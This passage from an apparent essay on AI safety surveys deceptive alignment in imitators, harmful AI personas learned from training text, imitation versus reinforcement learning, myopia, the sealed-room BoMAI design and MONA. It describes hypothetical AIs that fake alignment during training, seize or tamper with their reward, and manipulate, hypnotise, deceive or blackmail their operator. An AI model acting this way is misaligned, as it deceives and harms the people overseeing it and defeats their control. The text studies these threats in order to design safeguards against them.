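Krueger also argued that human data might not rule out an unlimited planner, because a network learns in stages and might learn to plan before it learns a person's limits. This would matter if the planner could keep its goal through the rest of training. Hubinger and colleagues describe how that might happen and call it deceptive alignment.

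In one example, a robot plays five rounds on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can change the robot after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If it goes to B in the first round, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would do what training rewards until training ended.

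Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The mesa-optimiser must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update. It must know that training selects it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something it does.

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument so that it applies to an imitator. In their version, a planner inside the network works out what the researcher would do and gives that as the network's prediction. Because the predictions are good, training doesn't change the planner. Once deployed, the planner stops imitating her and takes control. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples all involve RL, so applying the argument to imitation takes further work, and they think two of the argument's steps fail.

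One assumption is that the planner would know its situation. A planner survives in the network only if it helps to predict human behaviour. To do that, it needs to understand the outside world as a source of data, but it doesn't need to believe that its own environment will continue after the current calculation. It never observes the network affecting the outside world. It also doesn't need a view of what it is, since planning programs work without one. Training therefore gives the planner no reason to believe that it will persist through thousands of updates or that its predictions will protect it.

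The other step concerns whether the planner would survive training. The network must contain machinery that computes what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that machinery's output, and Cohen and Hutter write, "A rock could do that." A fixed connection would do the same job and free the planner's parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner also could not steer the training updates away from itself, because its only safe choice is to approve.

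Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade even if it shares parameters with the predictor. They compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings. If developers stop training it on recordings, updates that improve its work on pictures will gradually damage its ability to recognise artists. They say this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how developers build the network.

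Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a deceptive planner could survive training because its goal would "crystallise". Once the planner imitates perfectly, its goal no longer affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. Cohen and Hutter reply that pressure to reuse the parameters continues after that point. This pressure would presumably be weaker in a network with spare parameters, but neither side has measured it.

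The strongest reply comes from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible* (2023), part of their longer study *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A system that predicts people well must be able to model agents with long-term goals, so it will have the machinery for long-term planning. Training will not remove this machinery, because prediction depends on it. A later change would only have to connect it to a goal, which might be relatively easy. Knowledge of its own situation also eventually helps a system predict. For example, it can predict text about AI better if it understands how developers choose training data. Its own earlier outputs may also appear in that data. It would then see a network's effects on the outside world, which weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim that it never sees such effects.

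However, the same study gives several reasons to expect less deception from predictors than from other systems. Prediction is a short-term objective, and understanding its own situation helps a predictor less than it helps a system that acts in the world. The study's main argument concerns simplicity. Given a good model of the world, "predict the next word" is a simple goal, so a deceptive system with some other goal would have little advantage in simplicity. "Satisfy human preferences" is far more complicated, so a simple deceptive goal would have a larger advantage over it. But a predictor also needs a rule for which stream of data to predict, and a deceptive system might find a shorter rule.

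According to the study, this is the easiest problem of its kind among approaches that might be both safe and competitive, and repurposing is especially likely once developers add RL. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger recalls that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up pretrained models alone at 5 to 10 per cent. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that two of the four preconditions for deceptive alignment are unlikely to appear during pretraining.

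Cohen and Hutter's replies therefore make deceptive alignment less plausible for a pure imitator but don't rule it out. They are less reassuring about a system that starts as an imitator and is then trained with RL, because RL can reward the planning machinery for results.

### Harmful characters in the training data

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a different failure in a 2022 short story, *It looks like you're trying to take over the world*. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, an imitator comes to believe its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It expects the story to continue with the AI taking over and humanity dying out, so it makes this happen. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

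Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would not form this belief by default, since humans on Earth really did produce its data. Someone could set it up deliberately, as the makers of ChaosGPT did when they gave a language model a destructive role. Even then, they argue, the final step would fail, because a human author can write that an AI conquers the world but does not know how to do it, and an imitation of that author would lack that knowledge too.

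Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and other writing about AI affect how a predictive model behaves. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, mostly on web text, and varied only the material about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The questions were divided into two sets. The added documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, showed AIs choosing well or badly in scenarios like those in the first set. The second set had no matching documents.

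| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that harmful examples create a harmful character. The falls are more convincing, especially in the second set, where the models had not been trained on matching examples. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also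 did better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model has been trained on more examples of it.

These results are relevant to the first premise of Branwen's argument. An imitator may not decide unprompted that it is a character in a story about AI, but developers routinely tell language models that they are AI assistants, and the models then draw on what people have written about AI. A model can predict human writing accurately and still behave like the machines described in it, which complicates the simple safety argument's assumption that a good imitator behaves like a human. It can do this without a hidden planner, and the experiment gives no evidence that one exists.

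The experiment does not test the last premise, because choosing a harmful option from a list of two takes no skill. Cohen and Hutter's reply to it still holds for an imitator with no more knowledge than the author it imitates, but is less secure for a system trained on the writing of millions of authors that can combine what they know.

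## How capable imitation alone can make a system

Training rewards an imitator for matching its demonstrators, but the imitator can still outperform them in four ways. It can run faster and in many copies, average out individual mistakes, pool what many people know, and consult copies of itself. An imitator that only matched its demonstrators would be of limited use to a health agency that already employs good vaccine researchers.

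An imitator can get more done than the person it copies if it runs faster or if many copies run at once. A copy of a researcher running at a hundred times her speed would finish a year of her desk work in under four days. It would still get stuck on any problem she could never solve, and experiments on animals would take no less time.

### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in chess games from the site Lichess. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. The limit was 1300 for a second network and 1500 for a third. The networks received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or any reward for winning. The first two still played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not exceed the 1500 limit of its training data.

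The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a network picks each move with the probability p that it learned. At a lower temperature τ, it picks each move with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), which favours the likeliest moves. As τ approaches zero, it nearly always picks the likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network at temperature 1 cannot have a higher expected score than its best demonstrator, because it plays like a demonstrator chosen at random and its expected score is therefore the average of theirs.

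Suppose every player finds the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time. The other 60 per cent of their moves might be spread evenly over six different mistakes, or they might all be the same tempting mistake.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, mistakes spread out | Chance of the best move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

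A low temperature works like a majority vote, which helps only if people make different mistakes. In the chess experiment, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed to improve because stronger players differ less in their choices. They found less variety in those players' moves, though they could measure this only in common positions.

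Averaging therefore cannot correct an error that all the experts share. If every vaccine researcher holds the same false belief, a low temperature only makes the imitator repeat it more consistently. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### Pooling what many people know

Shared mistakes do less harm if people who know the subject better write more about it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a large network of invented facts, which no model could have learned elsewhere. They divided it into 5,000 subjects and created simulated experts, each of whom knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing got nearly every fact right, as long as there were enough experts and they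 wrote mainly about what they knew.

A harder test required the model to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. One expert might know which town a person came from, and another which country the town was in. After training on 80,000 examples of combining facts within a single expert's subject, the model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that crossed subjects, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. When it could write out the intermediate step, it correctly answered over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues did not study whether a model could discover skills that none of the experts had.

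Pooling many people's knowledge weakens the part of the safety argument that rests on human limits. A system that combines a vaccine researcher's knowledge with that of hackers, financiers and generals does not have the researcher's limits, even if it learned everything it knows from people with similar limits.

### A person who can consult copies of herself

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes the most ambitious route past human ability. Imagine a researcher with a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so its definition refers to itself.

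For the vaccine project, the top of the tree might look like this:

- Should the vaccine go into a human trial?
  - Did it harm any of the animals?
    - Which animals fell ill?
    - Could something else have made them ill?
  - Is there a dose that is both safe and effective?
    - What is the lowest dose that produced antibodies?
    - What is the lowest dose that caused harm?

Each copy answers one small question and passes the answer up. If every copy asked ten questions and the tree went six levels below the first, over a million copies would contribute to one answer, and each would only have to do work the researcher could do in an afternoon.

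To approximate this, developers would train an imitator to predict the answers she gives when she can ask the imitator itself for help. As the imitator improved, she would get better help and give better answers, which would become its new training data. The hope is that the whole tree is far more capable than she is, while each part of it still behaves as she would.

Christiano was unsure how well this would work. The system cannot be more capable than the predictor inside it, and he suspected it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between safety and capability, since a more guarded person gives safer answers but gets less done. A reader pointed out that the definition may have many solutions, some of them strange. For example, if the researcher always repeats what the machine tells her, any answer fits the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a broader objection in *Challenges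 to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano could answer each of his criticisms separately, but Yudkowsky saw no single concrete design in which all the answers held at once.

### When the copy cannot do what the person does

All four routes assume that the imitator can copy people well. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers what happens when it can't. In his example, a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

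The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures, the best imitation is for it to fail every time. The person knocks the pile over 5% of the time and never stacks slowly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour is therefore log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly.

A language model can have this problem even though it can type anything a person can type, because it may be unable to do the thinking behind the words. Suppose the researcher glances at a table of results and writes down the correct conclusion. An imitator that can't see the answer at a glance may write an equally confident sentence with the wrong conclusion, even though it could have reached the right one by working through the table row by row.

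Christiano's preferred fix was to score the system's actions or their results and train it to get a high score. That would teach the robot to stack slowly. But it would also make the system pursue a score, which imitation was supposed to avoid, and he hoped someone would find a way to fix imitation directly.

### Learning on the job

A researcher who joins the vaccine project knowing little about the virus may be an expert on it a year later. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that an imitator with fixed parameters cannot copy this process. His example is an imitator that watches another program learn the video game Breakout from scratch. The learner improves by changing its parameters millions of times. The imitator's parameters stay the same once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within the temporary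 calculations behind each move. Byrnes thinks it could copy the learner at one stage of its progress but could not keep improving as the learner does.

He accepts that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would find the learner's own algorithm and run it. Real networks search a much smaller set of programs. He writes that they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a familiar branch of mathematics, but not the process by which that person would build a new branch over years.

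One commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which nobody had run. Developers would remove all linear algebra from the training text, then give the finished model a textbook on it. He predicted that the model could not extend the subject, because the ideas in the book depend on one another and the model has to work them all out again for every word it produces, including the ideas in its own notes. The commenter thought that a model might learn to write explanations that it could understand immediately, and that RL could train it to do so.

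Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. That evidence is now dated. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have begun to solve open mathematical problems. But those models are not pure imitators, so their success does not show what a pure imitator could do.

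If Byrnes is right, an imitator needs some other process to update it if it is to keep up with a human researcher, and that process might not preserve the behaviour that made the imitator safe. In an exchange with Cole Wyeth, who wants to make and run copies of particular people, Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from players who are kind to the ghosts. If the program then continues learning by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

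Wyeth replied that the copy could learn as the person learns, with imitation still its only objective. He agreed that this would take a much better method of continued learning than anyone has now. Further training tends to make a network forget what it knew, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, companies use workarounds such as adding a few trainable parameters to a frozen model. A system that kept changing would also be harder to check, because many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume that the underlying model stays the same (*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, 2025).

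### What reinforcement learning adds

Christiano did not expect imitation to become dangerous as developers scaled it up. In *How common is imitation?* he wrote that such methods might "simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". Developers of language models have augmented imitation with RL. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a smaller set of selected examples, and then RL.

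Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, and describes a later shift towards large amounts of RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would mean that a year and a half of improvement came entirely from changes made after pretraining.

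The laboratories describe the second stage in similar terms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that RL teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. He also compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures put GPT-4o and o1 at almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 142.5. Since the two models predict text about equally well, the gap must come from later training. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed the RL stage of MAI-Thinking-1 to keep producing gains over many thousands of steps.

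Imitation still supplies much of a system's capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues from OpenAI's experience that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Prediction has also been improving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of models whose parameters anyone can download rises about half as fast as usual when the quality of prediction stays fixed. If that holds more widely, later training and extra computing time for each answer account for roughly half of recent progress.

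Cohen and Hutter's safety argument depends on the system's behaviour being hard to tell from a human's. RL instead trains the system to do whatever earns reward, and the gains the laboratories report come from this training. A KL penalty can keep the system close to its starting point, but the system is still not a pure imitator, so the argument does not cover it.

The argument may not apply even to a system trained only by imitation, because developers sometimes train one model to copy another's outputs, a method called distillation. Microsoft AI says it avoided distillation so that its model's abilities would be "learned, not inherited". A faithful copy of a model trained by RL would inherit that model's habits, including any reward hacking, and the fact that no human has ever taken over the world would not be evidence about what the copy might do.

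## Short planning horizons and the agent that cares about one episode

Reinforcement learning supplies much of the capability that imitation lacks, but it removes the assurance that a system will act as a person would. A short planning horizon is one way to limit such systems. They can still find methods that nobody has thought of, but they gain nothing from a plan whose reward comes after the horizon.

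### How discounting shortens the horizon

The simplest way to set a horizon is to stop adding up rewards after m steps. RL designers often shrink later rewards gradually instead. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and train the system to increase

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

If an agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, a reward 100 steps away counts γ¹⁰⁰ times as much as the same reward now. Suppose the agent can earn 0.5 per step forever by honest work, and the maximum reward per step is 1. It could instead work honestly for 100 steps while preparing to seize control of its reward, then collect 1 per step forever. This would add 0.5 × γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ) to its total discounted reward.

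| Discount factor (γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Total from honest work | Extra from seizing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a strong reason to seize the reward. At 0.9, it still has a slight incentive, but even a tiny risk of failure would outweigh the gain. The incentive disappears only at 0, where the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward. The ceiling on rewards also matters, because without one, a reward of 40,000 in 100 steps would outweigh a reward of 1 now, even at 0.9.

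### Three restrictions called myopia

Researchers use "myopia" for at least three restrictions. One is the discounting just described, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

Another way to shorten an agent's planning horizon is to have it ignore every reward after the current episode, a stretch of activity with a definite end. In an episode of 20 steps, the last reward counts as much as the first, and rewards in the next episode don't count. The agent may therefore plan 19 steps ahead at the first step and no steps ahead at the last.

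The remaining restriction is on causes rather than time. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes agents that optimise through some of their effects on the world and ignore others. Its main example is a network that learns to answer questions one at a time. Suppose a slightly wrong answer to one question would make the next question much easier. Training weakens the parts of the network that produced the wrong answer and strengthens whichever parts answered the easy question, including parts that had nothing to do with the manipulation. Training therefore tends not to reinforce manipulating the questions, even though manipulation would improve the network's overall score.

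A system with this restriction may make predictions about the distant future. For example, a program could forecast an epidemic ten years ahead without choosing its forecasts to influence the epidemic. But a system that ignores all later rewards may still earn its current reward in a way its designers wanted to rule out. In the comments on Demski's essay, Wei Dai pointed out that a capable system might improve its score on the current question by overwriting the computer's stored copy of the correct answer. Demski agreed that the different notions of myopia are not equivalent.

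Demski had long assumed that attempts to build agents of this kind would fail, because the agents would be under great pressure to use every path available. He came to doubt this after noticing how common such agents are. Learning usually means trying the same thing repeatedly and getting feedback each time, which divides experience into something like episodes.

All three restrictions are different from the length of task a system can complete, which evaluators usually measure by how long the task would take a person. A vaccine system that picks each day's experiment for that day's score could finish a two-year project if the scores guided it well. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in its proposal to train systems on one step at a time with an overseer's approval. A system with an unlimited horizon might still be unable to complete a ten-minute task.

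Myopia also does not make a system's judgements correct. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical agent meant to imitate people myopically. It sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire them, and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

### A sealed room with one door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that plans only to the end of the current episode. By "unambitious" they mean that the agent has no use for power in the outside world, not that it is satisfied with a good enough result.

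BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. An episode goes as follows:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after m steps, or earlier if the operator presses the button that opens the door.
4. If she presses the button early, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens.

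BoMAI chooses its actions in episode i to increase only

V = E[rᵢ,₁ + rᵢ,₂ + … + rᵢ,ₘ],

the total reward for that episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after she leaves. By then, the episode is over and she has entered all its rewards, so nothing that happens outside can raise the total.

Suppose an immunologist asks BoMAI for a vaccine research plan in an episode of 20 steps, and honest work would earn 0.6 per step, or 12 in total. After five steps, BoMAI could instead persuade her to run outside and connect it to the internet. It would have earned 3 by then and would get 0 for each of the remaining 15 steps. Even if it later conquered the world and gave itself the maximum reward in every future episode, those rewards would not count in its current choice.

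BoMAI could still benefit from power inside the room, including power over the operator. She is there to score tasks that have no automatic test, such as constructing a good argument, and not as a safety measure.

The design depends on the room not leaking information. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and the computer sits in a wall, out of her reach. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. They say she would face less risk than a coal miner, and think a nation or large company could afford the box. They also consider whether someone outside could track her movements from the neutrinos her body blocks, but a person blocks only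 about one every few years.

### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its actions lead to rewards. Like the imitator that asks before it acts, it keeps a weighted collection of models. Each is a world-model that gives the probability of every possible reply and reward after any sequence of actions. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the most plausible model and works out which actions would earn the most reward if that model were true.

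An agent also has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. For this purpose, a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all of BoMAI's actions in some episodes. Cohen said in an online discussion of an early version of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), that the alternatives he had considered were unsafe. He explained that an agent that explored thoroughly on its own would test every possible route to reward, including wiping out humanity, in case one of them was "a weird cheat code".

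The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

p = min(1, η × IG),

where η is a positive constant and IG is the expected information gain. This measures how much BoMAI expects an episode under the mentor's control to change its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. With η = 2 and an expected gain of 0.1, for example, the mentor takes over with probability 0.2.

The need for the mentor fades because BoMAI has only a limited amount to learn. On average, an episode provides at least p × IG of information, and since p is at most η × IG, this is at least p²/η. The total over all episodes cannot exceed BoMAI's initial uncertainty, which the designers make finite. It follows that

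E[p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …] ≤ η × (initial uncertainty) / (w(μ) × w(πʰ)),

where w(μ) and w(πʰ) are the weights that BoMAI gives at the start to the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor. If the right-hand side is B, the expected number of episodes in which the mentor has at least a 10 per cent chance of taking over is at most 100B. The probability must shrink towards zero, although the mentor may never become completely unnecessary.

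Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. More precisely, for any fixed margin, its expected reward falls short of hers by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. Its predictions become accurate both for the actions it takes and for those she would take, and it then chooses the plan with the higher predicted reward. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them, but this is speculation.

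Both results require that the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor are in BoMAI's collections from the start.

### The reward in the computer's memory

The door argument shows that outside power is in fact useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI acts on its world-model, which could be wrong about what the reward is. The operator's rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which can change later.

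In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In another, it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both fit every past episode perfectly. But they predict different rewards for a plan that tricks the immunologist into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. If this plan leaves less time for useful work, so that she enters only 8 during the episode, but the tampering then changes the stored total to 20, the first model predicts a reward of 8 and the second predicts 20.

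| Plan | If the reward is what she enters | If the reward is what the memory later holds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest research plan | 12 | 12 |
| Trick her into tampering | 8 | 20 |

Under the second model, outside power is useful to BoMAI again. Accurate prediction does not rule this model out, because the theorems guarantee accuracy only for the actions BoMAI and the mentor take, and neither has tried the trick. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram that looks safe does not guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

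They solve this by penalising world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each world-model is a computer program. During an episode, it must produce the replies and rewards using only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but cannot produce any rewards. The program's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

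A model in which the operator's entries are the reward needs to track only the room during an episode. It can leave the outside world unchanged until the episode ends and update it then. The tampering model has to produce its rewards before the episode ends, so it must use the limited workspace to compute what the operator will do after she leaves and how this will change the memory. That should take more cells. If it takes 50 more and β is 0.1, the tampering model starts with 10⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the first model. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions about what actually happens, so the evidence doesn't change this ratio.

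### The eventual-benignity theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with such a model has no incentive to influence the outside world to increase its current reward.

They then make the *space requirements assumption*: any model that is not benign, but predicts the future accurately enough, uses more memory during an episode than the true model. Given this and the earlier assumption that the true model is in the collection, they prove that

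P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's leading model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof shows that, with a harsh enough penalty, the leading model will very probably end up using no more memory than the true one. It also shows that the leading model becomes arbitrarily accurate. The proof assumes that any accurate model that small is benign, so the leading model will very probably end up benign.

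The assumption is plausible because modelling a room and its surroundings should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a model could describe the room slightly less precisely and use the memory saved to describe the outside world. To exclude this case, the assumption is limited to models that are almost perfectly accurate about everything BoMAI will observe from then on.

The evidence for this assumption is slight. For each of ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for RL, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that did better than average. Networks for larger environments tended to be larger. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units in the three simplest tasks, and 400 and 1,600 in the two most complex. However, those last two tasks were the same size by the measure used, so something other than size accounted for the fourfold difference between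 them. Cohen and colleagues present the results as a sign that the assumption can be tested. A direct test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of this kind.

A harsher penalty also lowers the weight of the true model. If the true model needs 1,000 memory cells, halving β divides its initial weight by more than 10³⁰⁰ and raises the limit on the mentor's involvement by about the same factor. BoMAI might need her far less than this limit allows, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

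### What might happen before the guarantee applies

The theorem does not give the episode at which BoMAI becomes safe, or any limit on how late that episode might be. It also does not rule out a disastrous episode before then.

Paul Christiano objected in the 2019 discussion that the guarantee was weaker than Cohen's aim. A wrong model loses weight whenever the agent acts on it and the result differs from the model's prediction. It can therefore cause trouble only a finite number of times, so an agent could become safe "eventually" through trial and error alone. Cohen replied that his proof did not rely on the agent trying anything dangerous, because the penalty was meant to rule out bad models before anyone tested them. The version they discussed penalised computing time rather than memory, but the later theorem also applies only in the long run.

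The published paper gives an informal argument about the early period. BoMAI should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can teach it this repeatedly in the episodes she controls. It would probably learn this long before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there, since it never observes that world directly. Cohen and colleagues call this argument "hand-waving". It also seems less convincing for a useful BoMAI than for an idle one, because an operator who wants a vaccine would type in a great deal about viruses, laboratories and people, which would help BoMAI understand the outside world.

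Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because to be sure of including the true model it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a method for playing games perfectly that is impractical for chess but came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope designers can add the same safety features to a practical general intelligence once one exists. Cohen accepted in the discussion that anyone who replaced part of the design with a faster approximation would have to check whether the design was still safe. The room and the episodes would be easy to carry over to a neural network, but the memory penalty would be harder, since such a network does not keep a weighted list of separate world-models.

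The later paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers myopia as one of five approaches to stopping agents from interfering with their own reward, and raises concerns about all five.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator thinks of its answers, so it has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as she can tell the difference. Christiano thought this would be a serious handicap in a world where other people had less restricted AI advisers.

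Wei Dai gave an example in which the door causes the problem. If the operator describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment, BoMAI would tell her no even if the true answer were yes, because she would otherwise leave and BoMAI would get no reward for the rest of the episode. Dai later suggested letting her enter a single reward for the whole episode whenever she liked, which would remove BoMAI's incentive to keep her in the room.

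Cohen and colleagues reply that a wrong answer is not a catastrophe, so people can learn from it and try again. If a vaccine plan fails, a better-informed team can go in and get a new plan, then spend the next episode asking for the best argument against it. Wei Dai objected that this argument would also be optimised to sound good, so the team would need a counterargument to it as well, and the number of episodes could grow exponentially.

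Some tasks avoid the problem because a machine can check the answer. Cohen suggested an automated system that makes a protein from BoMAI's text, measures what it does and sets the reward accordingly. He noted that this would put more strain on the seal of the room. For other tasks, the 2021 version proposes two variants:

- **A sealed debate.** Two agents argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides who wins. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither can gain by taking over the world to settle the debate.
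- **An agent that improves predictions.** At the end of an episode, the operator gives a probability for some event. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus it if the event does not. If she moves from 50 to 90 per cent, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11 if she is right, and falls to −2.30 if she is wrong.

The second variant gives BoMAI a reason to make the operator better informed, since misleading her would usually lower its score. This variant still needs the sealed room, because otherwise BoMAI could gain by taking power and replacing her with something better at prediction.

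### Harm done by advice outside the room

BoMAI is useful only if its advice has effects outside its box. One commenter in the 2019 discussion imagined it recommending wind farms, which might kill so many birds that pests multiplied. BoMAI would have no reason to foresee this unless the operator was likely to think of it too.

Wei Dai was more worried about the operator. He thought that if the conversations were long enough, there was more than a 90 per cent chance that BoMAI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis, or persuading her of a worldview that led her to give high rewards. She might then leave the room and spread these ideas, and extremely persuasive bad ideas could do lasting damage to humanity's prospects.

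Cohen answered that BoMAI would gain nothing from the ideas spreading, and that outcomes as surprising as a global catastrophe seldom happen unless something is optimising for them. He also suggested dividing the room in half, so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode if any appeared. Wei Dai thought that blocking one form of manipulation after another made it more likely that a catastrophic one would eventually turn up. They did not reach agreement. Cohen's argument shows that a deliberate catastrophe is unlikely, but it is less reassuring about accidents, because nobody has seen what a superhuman persuader does to people.

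Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to prevent the harm afterwards. But it can affect that world only through her, so she could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This assumes she knows which of her actions would carry out the threat.

Another commenter argued that the real source of safety was how easily the agent could manipulate the operator, since an agent that could get maximum reward by charming her would have no need to try anything harder. If the designers chose an operator who was very difficult to influence, the agent might look for another way to get the reward, such as using the computer's circuits to affect things outside the room. The commenter did not trust a door to contain a superintelligent system. Cohen said the safety came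 instead from BoMAI's lack of any goal in the outside world, but he accepted that it would lack such goals only if the room was secure.

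## Training on one step at a time with an overseer's approval

BoMAI plans to the end of its episode, and a sealed room prevents later events from affecting its reward. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) shortens the planning horizon to one step and needs no sealed room. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and presented it at a machine learning conference in July 2025. An agent that looked only one step ahead would usually be useless for a long project, so MONA adds an overseer who forecasts how useful each action will be later. Her forecast becomes part of the immediate reward.

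### The two objectives

A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it can react to. A step might be one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. At step i, let rᵢ be the ordinary reward and Aᵢ the overseer's approval of the action, and let T be the last step.

| Method | What training increases at step i |
|---|---|
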